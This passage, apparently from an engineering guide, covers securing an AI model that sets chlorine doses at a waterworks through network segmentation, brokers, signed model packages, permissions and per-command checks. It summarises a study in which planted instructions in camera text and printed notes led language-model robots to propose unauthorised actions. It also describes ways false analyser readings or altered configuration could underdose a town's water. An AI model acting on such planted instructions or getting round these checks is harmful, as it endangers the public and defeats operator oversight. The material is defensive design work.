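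The buffer network suits software that both plant and office staff use, including a model that also produces management reports, but it is the part of the plant most exposed to outsiders. SP 800-82 advises firewall rules that allow connections only between adjacent levels, so a dosing command sent from the buffer would have to pass through site operations before it reached the dosing zone. Each stop adds delay. A two-minute delay is 40 percent of the model's cycle, and if the effect of one dose hasn't shown up in the readings before the model sets the next, the model may correct the same shortfall twice and overshoot.

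A vendor's cloud offers computing power and expertise that a small waterworks can't afford, but it makes the town's dose depend on an internet connection. An outage is a bigger concern than the round trip, which takes perhaps a second. If the link fails for two hours, the station misses 24 doses. CISA and its partners list delay among the risks of putting AI into cloud supervisory systems, and advise owners to ask whether a vendor's product can run on the premises or without continuous internet access.

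IEC PAS 62443-1-6, published in 2025, is a guide to applying the 62443 family to the industrial internet of things, meaning plant devices with built-in network connections, often to a cloud. It allows for cloud services at the supervisory and control levels, which would include an AI supervisor. When an outside host performs a function of the control system, the owner has to secure the connection and also authenticate the service itself. This means listing the properties the service must have, such as availability and integrity, and verifying that it has them. A valid certificate shows that a dose setting came from the vendor's cloud, but not that the vendor is still running the model the waterworks approved.

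The plant's owner also still decides what risk is acceptable, no matter who operates the cloud. The document is guidance, and IEC automatically withdraws specifications of this kind after four years. The committee is revising the main standards to cover the same technology.

A separate zone on the premises is the best of the four options for a model that writes doses. The buffer network or a cloud can suit a model that only advises, because the owner can then remove the path back into the plant.

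### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway, or data diode, physically removes the return path. One side has a transmitter and the other has only a receiver, often with an optical fibre between them, so the receiving side cannot send anything back, not even an acknowledgement.

Ordinary network connections depend on replies, which the gateway blocks, so it needs helper software on both sides. A program on the plant side collects the readings and sends them across, and another on the far side rebuilds a copy of the data for the model to read. The sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it typically numbers the messages or sends each one more than once.

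SP 800-82 presents these gateways as an alternative to firewalls and gives the example of a gateway between levels 2 and 3, which may protect the controllers and field devices from an attack at level 3 or above. A firewall can also allow traffic in one direction only, but this depends on its software and rules, so an attacker who changes the rules can open the other direction.

This arrangement suits a model that only advises. Readings leave the control network, the model shows a suggested dose on a screen outside it, and the operator types the dose into the plant's own screen. An intruder who takes over the model can give the operator bad advice but can't send messages to the controller. ENEOS had a similar separation at Yokkaichi while its operators still entered the recommendations by hand.

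In a closed loop, the dose has to travel in the opposite direction from the readings, which the gateway doesn't allow. The owner could install a second gateway that points inwards. In *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, Labs quotes similar advice from Shahzad Khan, a consultant at Yokogawa, who recommends one-way diodes or brokered interfaces so that a model's insights can flow in without exposing critical control segments. Two opposed gateways are still safer than an open connection, since an intruder can't hold a two-way session with the controller or easily explore the network. But an attacker could still send harmful messages through the inward gateway, because its hardware enforces only the direction of traffic and doesn't check whether a message contains a dose, a new controller program or a command to stop the pump.

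### A write path for one setpoint

A broker can make that distinction. It is a small program on its own computer that receives messages from one side and holds them for the other side to collect. At the dosing station, the owner would put it in the conduit between the AI supervisor and dosing control, and a dose would reach the controller in these steps:

1. A one-way gateway copies five readings from dosing control to the model's server every ten seconds. They come from the two chlorine analysers and the flow, temperature and turbidity meters.
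2. Every five minutes, the model sends the broker a message with four fields: the setpoint's name, its value, the time and a sequence number.
3. The broker accepts the message only if it comes from the model's server, names the chlorine dose and has exactly those four fields. It discards anything else and logs the attempt.
4. A collector program in the dosing control zone asks the broker for the latest dose every ten seconds.
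5. The collector passes the value to the command check, and only a value that passes goes on to the controller.

The model's connection ends at the broker, which reads the four fields and stores them. The broker never forwards the traffic itself, so malicious code hidden outside those fields is not passed on. Only computers inside the dosing zone can open connections across its boundary, which they do to send readings out and fetch the dose.

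This design fits the joint guidance from CISA and its partners, who prefer architectures that push data out of the plant or pass it through a broker, "without granting persistent inbound access". They also recommend sending out only the features or summaries the model needs and, if data must reach the business network, using one-way transfers and staging buffers with an audit trail. Most of this advice concerns models that read plant data. Using a broker for commands extends it to a case the agencies would prefer owners to limit, so the design is compatible with their guidance, but they do not endorse it.

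With the broker in place, an intruder who takes full control of the model's server can do little more to the plant than someone who manipulates the model with false readings. Either attacker can set any dose the command check accepts, but cannot reprogram the controller or change the operator's screen without finding a flaw in the broker or the collector. Both programs should therefore be short enough for an engineer to read in full.

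If the model's server fails, the broker still holds the last dose, and a collector that kept fetching it would make the model appear to be running. The time and sequence number in each message prevent this, because the collector can reject a dose more than, say, 15 minutes old and hand over to the fallback controller.

### From threats to conduit rules

A risk assessment ends with goals such as "only the AI supervisor may change the dose". Somebody has to translate these goals into firewall rules, which name a source, a destination and a type of message. Medam and Quinelato (2026), in *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology*, propose a six-step method for this, developed for a car maker's plant network and then applied to a large battery installation.

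The analyst selects the goals that require a reduction in risk. For each one, the analyst asks what it protects, who might reach the protected asset, and whether a decision on the network could enforce the goal. The analyst then picks the enforcement point, writes the rules, merges duplicates, and checks that every rule traces back to a threat and that every goal has a rule or a stated reason for having none. The analyst also sets a default for every kind of request, so that the network refuses or quarantines any request that matches no rule.

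The method often turns one goal into two rules, applied at different points. An identity check at the boundary decides who may enter, but it can't distinguish reading a value from changing it, so a second check has to inspect the command itself. In the car plant, old controllers use Modbus, a simple industrial protocol, and accept its commands from any sender. Medam and Quinelato put a filter in front of them that lets suppliers read values and blocks all four of the protocol's common write commands. In the battery example, only the control-room role may write setpoints, and vendors may only read.

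The dosing station needs a finer filter than either of these. Modbus uses the same command to write a single value whether that value is the chlorine dose or the pump's operating mode, and only the address differs. A rule that let the model use this command at any address would allow too much, so the filter has to check the address as well as the command. With that addition, the method gives the station a short list of rules.

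| From | To | Permitted | Threat it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing control | AI supervisor | Five named readings, outward only | An intruder on the model's server explores the plant |
| AI supervisor | Broker | One named setpoint | The server sends other commands |
| Dosing control | Broker | Requests for the latest dose | An outside computer opens a connection to the controller |
| Dosing control | Historian | Readings | Somebody alters records from another machine |
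| Buffer network | AI supervisor | Signed model files, while staff hold the path open | A false update arrives unnoticed |
| Anywhere else | Anywhere else | Nothing, with a log entry | Whatever the analyst failed to foresee |

The model builds its own short history from the readings it receives, so it has no read access to the historian. Altered historian records can therefore affect the dose only if the model is retrained on them.

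Medam and Quinelato also propose a requirement that has no equivalent in the standards they checked. Each set of network rules carries the version number of the risk assessment it is based on. If that number doesn't match the assessment's version, the new rules don't take effect until somebody has reconciled the two. This would suit a plant that gives its model more authority over time. When the owner moves the model from advice to closed-loop control, the risk assessment changes, and firewall rules written for an advisory model shouldn't stay in force without review or gain a hasty exception.

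In the car-plant example, Medam and Quinelato derived 23 rules from 37 threats and 24 goals. They took on 13 of the goals, of which the rules covered 11, and left the other 11 for later. They worked only on paper, without running the rules against real traffic, and didn't rate how feasible each attack was. The work therefore shows that an analyst can trace a rule back to a threat, but not yet that the rules stop attackers. Their filter also covers only traffic that crosses the suppliers' conduit. A command from a machine already inside the control zone doesn't pass through it, which is another reason not to put the model beside the supervisory servers.

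### Deny by default, island mode and fail close

Two system requirements of IEC 62443 apply directly to this design. Part 3-3 (IEC, 2013) gives optional enhancements for each requirement and lists which ones apply at each security level. An owner who has set a target security level of 3 for restricted data flow can therefore look up what the boundary must be able to do.

SR 5.1, on network segmentation, requires a control system to be able to separate its networks from other networks, and its critical control networks from less critical ones. At SL 1, this separation can be logical, created by switch and firewall settings. SL 2 adds physical separation from non-control networks, with separate cables and switches. At SL 3, the control network must also get its basic services, such as address lookup, without relying on the office network. SL 4 adds logical and physical isolation of critical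 networks.

SR 5.2 requires the system to be able to monitor and control traffic at the boundaries between zones. SL 2 adds the rule in the last row of the table, which is to deny traffic by default and allow it by exception. SL 3 adds island mode and fail close. Island mode lets operators cut all communication across the boundary, for example while an attack is spreading through the office. Fail close means that a boundary device blocks traffic when it breaks down, and it must do so without disturbing the safety functions.

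The AI supervisor's location determines whether it stays available in island mode. If the model runs in a cloud, cutting the outside link removes it from service in the middle of an emergency. If it runs in its own zone on the premises, operators can isolate the whole site and the model keeps managing dosing. They can also isolate dosing control by itself, which cuts off the model too, and they would want to do so if they suspected its server was compromised.

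Fail close has a similar drawback, because a broken firewall or broker stops the doses. ISAGCA, an alliance that ISA set up to promote the standards, notes that under Part 3-3, security measures must not harm essential functions unless a risk assessment supports it. Essential functions include the control function and the operator's ability to see and manipulate the equipment. If the station couldn't dose without its model, the model's conduit would arguably be part of an essential function, and a boundary that fails closed would conflict with that rule. The owner avoids the conflict by making sure the controller can always keep dosing without the model. Stouffer and colleagues add that owners should define how much loss of communication a component can tolerate, so that one missed message doesn't set off an emergency response.

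The wording of both requirements is weak because it only requires the system to "provide the capability". A plant can satisfy SR 5.2 with an island-mode switch that nobody has ever used. A certificate doesn't show whether the dosing controller will cope when someone uses the switch, so the plant needs a drill to find out.

Owners also can't buy boundary protection as part of the supervisory software. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, a compliance table for one such package, marks zone boundary protection, deny by default, island mode and fail close as "Not Applicable" because they are requirements for network devices. That is fair for a software supplier, but a buyer who sees only the certificate might assume that someone has already secured the boundary.

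NIST SP 800-53, the US catalogue of controls, contains a similar rule. *Deny By Default — Allow By Exception*, as reproduced on myctrl.tools, is in the moderate and high baselines and applies to both inbound and outbound traffic. Stouffer and colleagues say that control of outbound traffic varies considerably in practice, and they advise owners to consider making outbound rules as strict as inbound ones. If a model's server can open connections to the internet, an intruder can use it to send data out and receive instructions.

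### False data on a permitted conduit

Some people in the industry think segmentation solves most of the problem. Labs quotes Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, who says that if a plant follows the 62443 standards, "then you should have little risk from embedded AI". He reasons that zones and conduits allow only the communication the owner has explicitly permitted, so any unpermitted connection from an embedded model to something outside its zone fails.

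Suppose a waterworks buys a new analyser with a built-in model that sends readings to its maker and accepts updates. If the network denies traffic by default, neither the readings nor the updates get through until the owner writes a rule allowing them. The same default blocks an employee's unapproved AI tool and a thief who uses the model's password from another computer. The joint guidance notes that some devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work, so the owner may face pressure to allow an exception, but someone still has to approve it and sign for it.

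Reynolds's argument concerns where messages may go, but false readings can travel along permitted routes. In the earlier attack, both analysers read too high. The one-way gateway carries the five named readings, and the model lowers the dose. The broker receives one message from the right server with the right name and four fields, and the collector fetches it. The water leaves the plant with too little chlorine even though every rule in the table has worked.

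A defender of his view could reply that IEC 62443 requires more than building zones. The owner also lists threats in the Part 3-2 risk assessment, and has to deal with false readings if they are on the list. This is a good reply, and it is the reason for writing down the assumption that the readings are true. But under the standard, the owner still has to find the countermeasure. Authentication would help only in part, because many sensors can't authenticate themselves. Stouffer and colleagues warn that an attacker can therefore replay, modify or forge data at this level. The same limit applies in Medam and Quinelato's battery example, where the rules control who may send commands at the grid connection but false measurements are left to detection.

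So following IEC 62443 reduces the risk from an AI supervisor's connections, while the risk from an analyser that someone has already altered stays about the same. Segmentation reduces the number of people who could alter the analyser over the network, but it doesn't prevent physical tampering at the sample line.

Segmentation can make independent measurements harder to falsify together. For the most critical processes, SP 800-82 suggests that owners consider a separate network for monitoring field devices. At the dosing station, both analysers share the dosing control zone, so one intrusion can change both. The owner could move one of them to its own zone with its own conduit. A one-way gateway out of the safety zone would also let systems elsewhere in the plant compare the trip sensor's reading with the analysers' without opening a path to the trip.

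## Access control: who may change the model and what the model may change

Zones and conduits limit which machines can exchange messages with the model's server. The owner still has to decide who may load a new model onto that server and what the model's account may do on the machines it can reach. People and programs change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training data, prompts, thresholds and configuration through the model interface. The model changes the plant through a separate control interface, which covers the setpoints it may write.

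At the dosing station, the model uses the control interface 288 times a day, usually with nobody watching. Staff and the vendor use the model interface perhaps four times a year, and they can wait a week for a second signature. If one administrator account has rights to both interfaces, anyone who steals its password can replace the model and also set doses directly.

Much of the official advice on OT accounts is in CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide dated 29 April and written with the FBI and the US Departments of War, Energy and State. The guide assumes that an intruder is already inside the network. It doesn't discuss AI, but much of its advice applies to a model's account with little change.

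### Signing the whole model package

The dose depends on the model's configuration as well as its weights. The dosing model aims to leave 0.8 mg/L of chlorine in the treated water, and a configuration file sets that target. Suppose an intruder changes the target to 0.2 mg/L on a day when the water uses up 0.8 mg/L. The model then settles at a dose of 1.0 mg/L, the lowest permitted, and the town gets the same underdosed water as it would if both analysers read 0.6 mg/L too high. Comparing the sensors would not reveal the change, because their readings are all correct.

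The owner therefore has to protect the configuration as strictly as the weights. One way is to put everything that affects the dose into a single signed package:

1. The vendor combines the weights, the configuration, the thresholds and a list of software versions, and computes a hash of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. The vendor signs the hash with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one.
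3. The waterworks runs its acceptance tests. If the package passes, the process engineer and the water quality manager each add a signature, with keys the vendor doesn't hold.
4. The model's server checks all three signatures whenever it loads the package, and refuses to run the model if one is missing or wrong.

The vendor's signature shows where the package came from. The other two signatures show that the waterworks approved this version for this station, so an intruder who tricks the vendor into signing a malicious file still has to get it past the tests. The standing prompt of an assistant built on a language model needs the same protection, because anyone who can edit it can change the advice operators receive.

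Signatures don't expire by themselves, so last year's package still has three valid signatures even if it has a flaw that the vendor has since fixed. The server therefore also needs a list of the versions it may run. Signing protects the package on its way to the server, but it is much less effective against an intruder who has administrator rights on the server and can switch off the check in step 4.

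Training data is harder to sign because the historian adds to it every few seconds. The vendor can freeze a copy before each training run and record its hash in the package. If engineers later find that someone altered some of the records, they can tell which versions of the model were trained on them. The vendor does not need write access to the historian, because training requires only a copy of the data.

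This scheme does not work for a model that keeps learning while it runs, because its weights no longer match the approved hash after the first adjustment. The station's owner therefore freezes the weights between releases. An owner who wants continuous learning would have to accept that the signatures cover only the initial weights.

### Separating the people who train, approve and install

SP 800-53 covers this division of work in AC-5. As reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, the control requires an organisation to document which individuals' duties need separating and to set access rights to match, so that abuse is difficult for anyone acting alone. Under its guidance, staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit functions.

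At the station, the vendor trains the model, the engineer and the manager approve it, and a control technician installs it. The technician also creates the accounts, so the change log goes to a monitoring system that the town's IT department runs, where the technician can't delete entries. Each entry records who asked for the change, who approved it, the old and new values, the reason and the time.

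A waterworks with three technical staff will struggle to keep all these roles separate, especially during the summer holidays. Separating the vendor from the plant is easiest, because they are already different organisations. But the owner loses even that separation if the vendor has a permanent administrator login and installs its own updates. This arrangement is convenient, but it gives anyone who steals the login the same access as the vendor.

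CISA and its partners want every change to go through a formal management-of-change process. Reviewers consider the engineering, the effect on safety, physical limits such as weight and power, disruption to operations, and maintenance. Weight and power have little relevance to a new model file, but the other criteria apply well. Managers then authorise the change, and staff make a full backup immediately before and after it. The backup should include the previous signed package so that staff can return to it.

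Five reviews are justified even for a change to one number. Lowering the minimum dose from 1.0 to 0.8 mg/L could let the model send out water with no chlorine left in it on the day in the example. Raising the maximum from 2.5 to 4.0 mg/L could let false readings drive the remaining chlorine to 3.2 mg/L, four times the target, without activating the trip. The agencies acknowledge that this process is almost always slower than patching in an office, and recommend a faster route for flaws that attackers are known to exploit. That route makes sense for the server's operating system, but there is rarely a good reason to rush a change to a dose limit.

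### The model's identity and credentials

The model needs its own account. If it shared the operators' login, staff couldn't tell from the log whether a person or the model had changed the dose, and they couldn't block a compromised model without locking out the operators.

At the station, the model logs on only to the broker, the program that holds each dose until the dosing zone collects it. The model's server has a certificate, a digital document that ties a name to a public key, and proves its identity with the matching private key. At SL 3, SR 1.5 of IEC 62443-3-3 requires hardware protection for the credentials of software and devices. An intruder who controls the server can still use a key locked in a chip, but can't copy it to another computer. The standard also calls for a way to block interactive logins by accounts that run critical services, so nobody should be able to log on as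 the model from a screen.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. Suppose the certificate lasts 24 hours and the server renews it every 8. A thief who copied the certificate and key from a server without the protective chip could use them for a day at most, unless the thief could also renew the certificate. If the renewal service fails, staff have at least 16 hours to repair it before the model loses access. Once the certificate expires, the model can no longer write doses, and the controller has to keep running without the model.

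CISA and its partners usually prioritize signing messages over encrypting them, partly because an expired certificate won't halt operations if the messages remain readable. They also advise against any trust relationship between the office's identity system and the plant's. If the station relied on the office's system, an intruder with administrator rights on that system could issue a certificate in the model's name.

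For people, the guide recommends "just-in-time" access, which grants elevated rights only when someone needs them and for a limited period. Operators often use it to confine a vendor's remote connection to a maintenance window. It suits a vendor who connects four times a year but would do little to restrict the model, which needs its one permission every five minutes.

### A permission table for the station

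The guide describes read and write permissions for individual data points inside a controller. The model may write to only one point, the dose setpoint. It may not change controller programs, alarms or trips. If it could change the low-chlorine alarm threshold, an intruder on its server could both underdose the town's water and silence the alarm, much as the attackers in the FBI's April advisory disabled alarm logic.

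| Who or what | Proof of identity | Rights over the model | Rights over the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Certificate, renewed every 8 hours | Load the approved package | Write the dose setpoint |
| Operator | Personal login in the control room | Switch the model off or on | Set the dose by hand, acknowledge alarms |
| Process engineer | Personal login and a token | Approve packages, with the manager | Change limits, alarms and programs, with the manager's approval |
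| Vendor | Named person, token, two-hour window | Deliver signed packages to the buffer network | None |
| Monitoring system | Its own certificate | Read logs and hashes | Read measurements and doses |

Nobody listed in the table can change the trip over the network, because no network connection leads to it. An engineer has to go to the cabinet. The guide recommends a second factor for changes to the firmware or logic of critical systems and notes that plants often use physical access as that factor. A key that somebody must turn at the controller is a good second factor against a remote intruder on the model's server.

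When an operator sets the dose by hand, the controller ignores the model until the operator switches the model back on. The button that stops the pump needs no login. CISA and its partners call emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggest "break-glass" accounts, which staff use only in an emergency, for a short time and under close audit. The operator's emergency account should give more control over the pump but no rights over the model package, since nobody needs to retrain a model in an emergency.

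Old equipment may be unable to enforce the permissions in the table. The agencies note that most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption, so the owner may have to put a filter in front of the controller to enforce them, as in the car plant.

### What the two frameworks require

An owner can match the permission table to specific requirements, but several of them cover less than their titles suggest.

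| Requirement | What it covers | At the station |
|---|---|---|
| SR 1.1 | Identifying and authenticating human users | Personal logins for operators, engineers and vendor staff |
| SR 1.2 | The same for software and devices, from SL 2 | Separate certificates for the model and the monitoring system |
| SR 2.1 | Enforcing the permissions of human users, and of software and devices from SL 2 | The permission table |
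| SR 3.4 | Detecting, recording, reporting and preventing unauthorised changes to software and information | Hash checks on the model package |
| AC-3 | Enforcing approved authorisations | The broker and controller refuse anything outside the table |
| AC-5 | Separating the duties of individuals | Different people train, approve and install |
| AC-6 | Limiting users, and processes acting for them, to the access their tasks need | One writable setpoint for the model |

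At SL 1, the model needs no identity, because SR 1.2 doesn't apply and the base requirement of SR 2.1 covers only human users. Both requirements cover software from SL 2, and SL 3 requires each program to have a unique identity. An owner who set the target for the AI supervisor's zone at SL 1 because the supervisor is only software would therefore remove the requirements that cover the model.

SR 3.4 requires protection against unauthorised changes, which the owner can check for with hashes. It doesn't specifically require signatures, so an owner who wants signed packages should require them in the vendor's contract. At SL 3 and above, the system must also notify staff automatically when it finds a discrepancy.

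Supervisor override, required from SL 3, is one of two enhancements of SR 2.1 that are easy to misread. It lets a supervisor temporarily override a human user's current permissions. A shift supervisor might use it to let an operator set an unusually high dose for an hour. It doesn't concern people overruling an AI supervisor, so its presence on a certificate doesn't show that operators can take control of the dose back from the model.

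Dual approval, required only at SL 4, means that two people must agree to an action that could seriously affect the process. A chlorine dose is arguably such an action, but having two people approve each of the 288 daily doses would be impractical. A sensible reading is that two people must approve changes to the limits, but doses within the limits need no approval. The dosing station's target is SL 3, so the owner may omit dual approval, but the engineer and manager already provide it by jointly approving new packages and limits.

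The control software might not support supervisor override or dual approval. WinCC OA's vendor marks it "Fail" for both. CIP's *iec62443-4-2-FR-2*, a compliance table for an open-source platform, lists supervisor override as supported and dual approval as unsupported. An owner can still get dual approval by requiring two signatures on the package, or two names on a paper form before the technician turns the key.

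The SP 800-53 controls include software more readily. CSF Tools' *AC-3* reproduces NIST's text, which covers "users or processes acting on behalf of users", and lists the control in the OT baselines of SP 800-82. The discussion in *AC-6 Least Privilege* extends the principle to system processes and suggests creating extra accounts and roles where necessary. When a model acts alone, it may be unclear which user it acts on behalf of, so the owner should name that person. At the station, the model acts for the process engineer, who is responsible for its permissions.

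MITRE ATT&CK's *Authorization Enforcement* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks and defences, lists IEC 62443's SR 2.1 and NIST's AC-3 under the same defence, so much of the evidence an owner collects for one should also serve for the other.

### Roles in OPC UA

Many plants exchange data through OPC UA, a standard that lets equipment and software from different makers read and write each other's values. A device or program that offers data runs an OPC UA server, which presents each value as a node. A client, such as the dosing model, opens a session with the server to read or write those nodes.

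Permissions belong to roles, and the owner can set them for a group of nodes or for a single node. The server grants roles to a client when the session begins. According to the OPC Foundation's *4.12 Roles*, the server can grant a role based on the user's identity, the application and the security of the connection. Someone who stole the model's password but connected with the wrong application certificate could therefore get a session with fewer rights, or no useful ones.

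The OPC UA standard suggests a set of roles, but none of them fits the model. As the OPC Foundation describes them, an Observer may read live and historical data but can't write the dose. An Operator may also write "some live data", which could include much more than the dose, and call some methods, which are functions the server runs on request. An Engineer may change configuration data. The Supervisor role doesn't fit an AI supervisor, despite its name. In the copy of version 1.04 hosted by node-opcua, its suggested permissions include calling methods but not writing live data, so the model would be unable to set the dose but might be able to start or stop equipment.

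OPC Labs, a software maker, criticises the suggested permissions as imprecise and incomplete. The table never defines terms such as "live data", so two suppliers could reasonably give their Operator roles different powers. It is safer to create a role for the model that can write only to the node holding the dose in the broker. The OPC Foundation's *OPC 10000-18* (2025) defines functions for adding a role and assigning identities and applications to it. Anyone who can call those functions can widen the model's authority, so the owner should restrict access to them as tightly as access to the dose limits.

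Role-based access control works only if the product supports it. Servers may implement all, some or none of the standard's role mechanisms, and the software maker Prosys OPC points out that each server does its own permission checks. A role defined on the broker therefore does not protect a second server that exposes the same setpoint to anyone who connects.

In April, the OPC Foundation (2026) announced that it would convert more than 430 companion specifications into formats that AI systems can search and query. These specifications define what the data from a particular kind of machine means. An agent with access to them is less likely to confuse a chlorine dose with a chlorine reading, or milligrams per litre with grams per hour. The announcement contains no new roles or permissions for agents. An agent that can interpret a plant's variables better is more useful, but it is also better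 at finding the ones it can write to, so the owner still has to restrict it.

### When a deceived model stays within its rights

A command can be physically safe but unauthorised. If the dosing model set a dose of 2.9 mg/L on the day in the example, 2.1 mg/L would remain in the water. The trip allows up to 4.0 mg/L, so it would not stop the pump, even though the owner never permitted a dose above 2.5 mg/L.

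Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, study how robots controlled by a language model can take actions that are physically safe but unauthorised. In their example, a hospital robot has orders to deliver medicine to Station 101, but a printed notice redirects it to Station 103. A safety check approves the new route because it is free of collisions, even though the operator never authorised the change. In their design, the operator signs a structured mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects, places and limits, and an expiry time. A fixed program compares each action with that mission, a separate safety gate checks for physical danger, and the robot moves only if the action passes both checks.

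Chepuri and Srivastava first built seven legitimate actions and eleven unauthorised ones that were physically harmless, so that the safety gate alone would accept them. It accepted all eleven. When they added the authorisation check, it blocked all eleven and allowed all seven legitimate actions. They then ran 240 attacks on two language models, with false instructions disguised as camera text, speech or printed notes. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120. The check rejected all 109 proposals, regardless of which model made them.

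The check compares fields in a proposed action with fields in a signed list, so its perfect score of 109 rejections shows that the program works as written. The score does not estimate how often the check would catch a clever attack. The live attacks targeted the language models, not the check, and Chepuri and Srivastava used neither a simulator nor a physical robot. In an early run, the check wrongly accepted a return to base because the mission had left out the condition that the battery must be low. After the researchers added the condition and replayed the action, the check rejected it.

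Much of the design should carry over to a plant, where the problem is simpler. A robot's mission has to describe rooms, objects and tools, while the dosing model's mission needs only one variable, a range and an expiry date. The check would reject a dose of 2.9 mg/L or an attempt to change the pump's mode, whether the cause was a planted instruction or an intruder on the server. Each signed mission also names one robot, and other robots reject it. A vendor that serves 40 towns could likewise name the waterworks in each permission, so that a permission issued for one would not work at another. As in the battery case, the check would not enforce a limit that the owner forgot to write down.

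The result doesn't hold when readings are false. Chepuri and Srivastava assume that the robot's information about its own state is trustworthy, and they warn that if the robot reports Room 101 while standing in Room 103, a correct check may approve an action in the wrong place. An attacker who makes both analysers read 0.6 mg/L too high creates the same problem at the station. The model writes 1.0 mg/L, and its permissions allow this even though it underdoses the town.

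The owner could narrow that right by setting a minimum dose. With a minimum of 1.4 mg/L, the same attack would leave 0.6 mg/L in the water instead of 0.2. But on a cold, clear day, when the water uses up only 0.3 mg/L, that minimum would leave 1.1 mg/L, well above the model's target, even without an attack. A minimum that changed with the weather would avoid this, but someone would have to make sure the temperature and turbidity readings it relied on were correct.

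## Checking each command before it reaches a controller

A dose that is right on a clear, cold day can be far too low after a storm. A fixed list of permissions can't account for this, so the command check has to decide whether the dose is right for current conditions. At the dosing station, the check runs inside the dosing control zone on each dose after the collector fetches it from the broker. It can test whether the dose is within range, whether it has changed too quickly, whether it follows rules that depend on the plant's state, and what effect it has in a simulation. Each test costs more to build and maintain than the one before.

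### Four tests for one dose

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Unlike the earlier examples, it includes the 30 minutes that water takes to travel from the dosing point to the analysers. The morning's water was clear and cold and used up only 0.4 mg/L of chlorine, so at a dose of 1.6 mg/L the analysers read 1.2 mg/L, above the target of 0.8 mg/L. The model proposes cutting the dose by half the excess, to 1.4 mg/L.

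Meanwhile, a storm has made the incoming water cloudy. That water will use up 1.0 mg/L, but the analysers won't show it for half an hour. The model also reads the turbidity meter but gives it too little weight.

| Test | What it needs | Limit at the station | Result for 1.4 mg/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The permitted range | 1.0 to 2.5 mg/L | Pass |
| Rate of change | The last accepted dose | A change of at most 0.3 mg/L every five minutes | Pass, with a change of 0.2 |
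| State rules | Current readings and a list of rules | No decrease while either analyser reads below 0.6 mg/L | Pass, because both read 1.2 |
| Simulation | A model of how the station responds | At least 0.5 mg/L left in the water over the next hour | Fail, with 0.4 left |

The range test takes two comparisons, and an engineer can verify it by reading it. The owner must also choose what happens to a value outside the range. In a secure-coding practice reproduced by Inst Tools, the controller forces such a value back into a safe range. If the model proposed 2.9 mg/L, the controller would give the town 2.5 mg/L, the largest dose allowed, in response to a command that makes no sense. Rejecting the command and keeping the last accepted dose is usually better. The station does this in the command check, and the controller still forces values into range as a backup.

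A rate limit can slow an attack, but this one would not have slowed the earlier example with frozen analysers, where the dose rose by exactly 0.3 mg/L at each step. If the controller capped each change at 0.1 mg/L, the climb from 1.6 to 2.5 mg/L would take 45 minutes instead of 15, giving operators more time to take a hand sample. But the lower cap would also slow the response to a real storm, when raising the dose from 1.4 to 2.0 mg/L would take 30 minutes.

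State rules check a command against the plant's current condition. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) describes a control loop that does this for heating and cooling a room. A language model proposes an action, and a separate layer screens it against ranked rules before it takes effect. The decision depends on the room's thermal state and the previous action. Someone who knows the process has to write these rules and revise them when the plant changes.

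The simulation estimates from the turbidity and temperature that the new water will use up 1.0 mg/L. A dose of 1.4 mg/L would leave only 0.4, so the simulation rejects it. The current dose of 1.6 would leave 0.6, so the station keeps it. The simulation has to cover more than the 30-minute travel time, because a ten-minute run would include only the morning's water and approve the lower dose. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) had already paired language-model agents with a simulated plant that tries out actions before they reach the real one.

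An engineer who saw this rejection could add a simpler state rule that forbids any decrease while turbidity is rising. The rule would catch the same case without a simulator, but only if someone had thought to write it beforehand. However, a simulator with a poor estimate of chlorine use will block good doses or approve bad ones.

MITRE's *Validate Program Inputs* (2023) recommends that programs check the format and content of inputs and keep values within their intended operating ranges, and that the field controller enforce those ranges. An invalid input should lead to a predetermined safe value or a known safe state, with a log entry or an alert. MITRE lists the practice under SR 3.5 (input validation) and SR 3.6 (deterministic output) of IEC 62443-3-3, and under control SI-10 (information input validation) of NIST SP 800-53. The range test closely matches this description, but the simulation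 goes well beyond it. A buyer who sees SR 3.5 on a certificate should therefore ask which tests the product runs.

The safe state after a rejection depends on the process. SP 800-82 leaves the choice to the owner and gives the example of a valve that fails closed and disrupts cooling. Stopping the chlorine pump after every rejected dose would be a similar mistake, so the station holds the last accepted dose.

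### The same command in two plant states

A check based only on the command can't replace one that also uses the plant's current state. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, showed this for language models that decide whether to allow typed commands to industrial controllers. In their main example, an operator types "set machine speed to 100 RPM". The model should allow the command if the light curtain, a beam that detects a person reaching into the machine, is clear, and deny it if something is blocking the beam.

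The researchers built 15 such pairs from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair combines one command with two machine states that require opposite answers. In 12 pairs, the states differ in only one variable. Four language models judged each case first from the text alone, then with the equipment's rules added, and finally with both the rules and the machine's current values. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both cases correctly.

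| Model | Text only | Text and rules | Text, rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The three successes without state were due to chance, because the model gave different answers to identical prompts. Having the state values made a correct answer possible but didn't guarantee it. Llama 3.1 8B still denied 94 percent of all cases when it had them.

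Ordinary accuracy hid much of this. The full test had 50 cases, 33 of them unsafe. From text alone, Mistral Small denied everything and got 66 percent right, while Mistral 7B allowed everything and got 34 percent right. Neither model could tell a clear light curtain from a blocked one, and their scores differed only because most of the cases were unsafe.

The proof that text alone cannot settle these cases is short. Any fixed procedure that sees only the command receives the same input in both states, so it gives the same answer twice. The correct answers differ, so it is wrong once. Guessing doesn't help either. If a procedure allows the command with probability *q*, it is right with probability *q* in the safe state and 1 − *q* in the unsafe one:

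expected correct answers per pair = *q* + (1 − *q*) = 1

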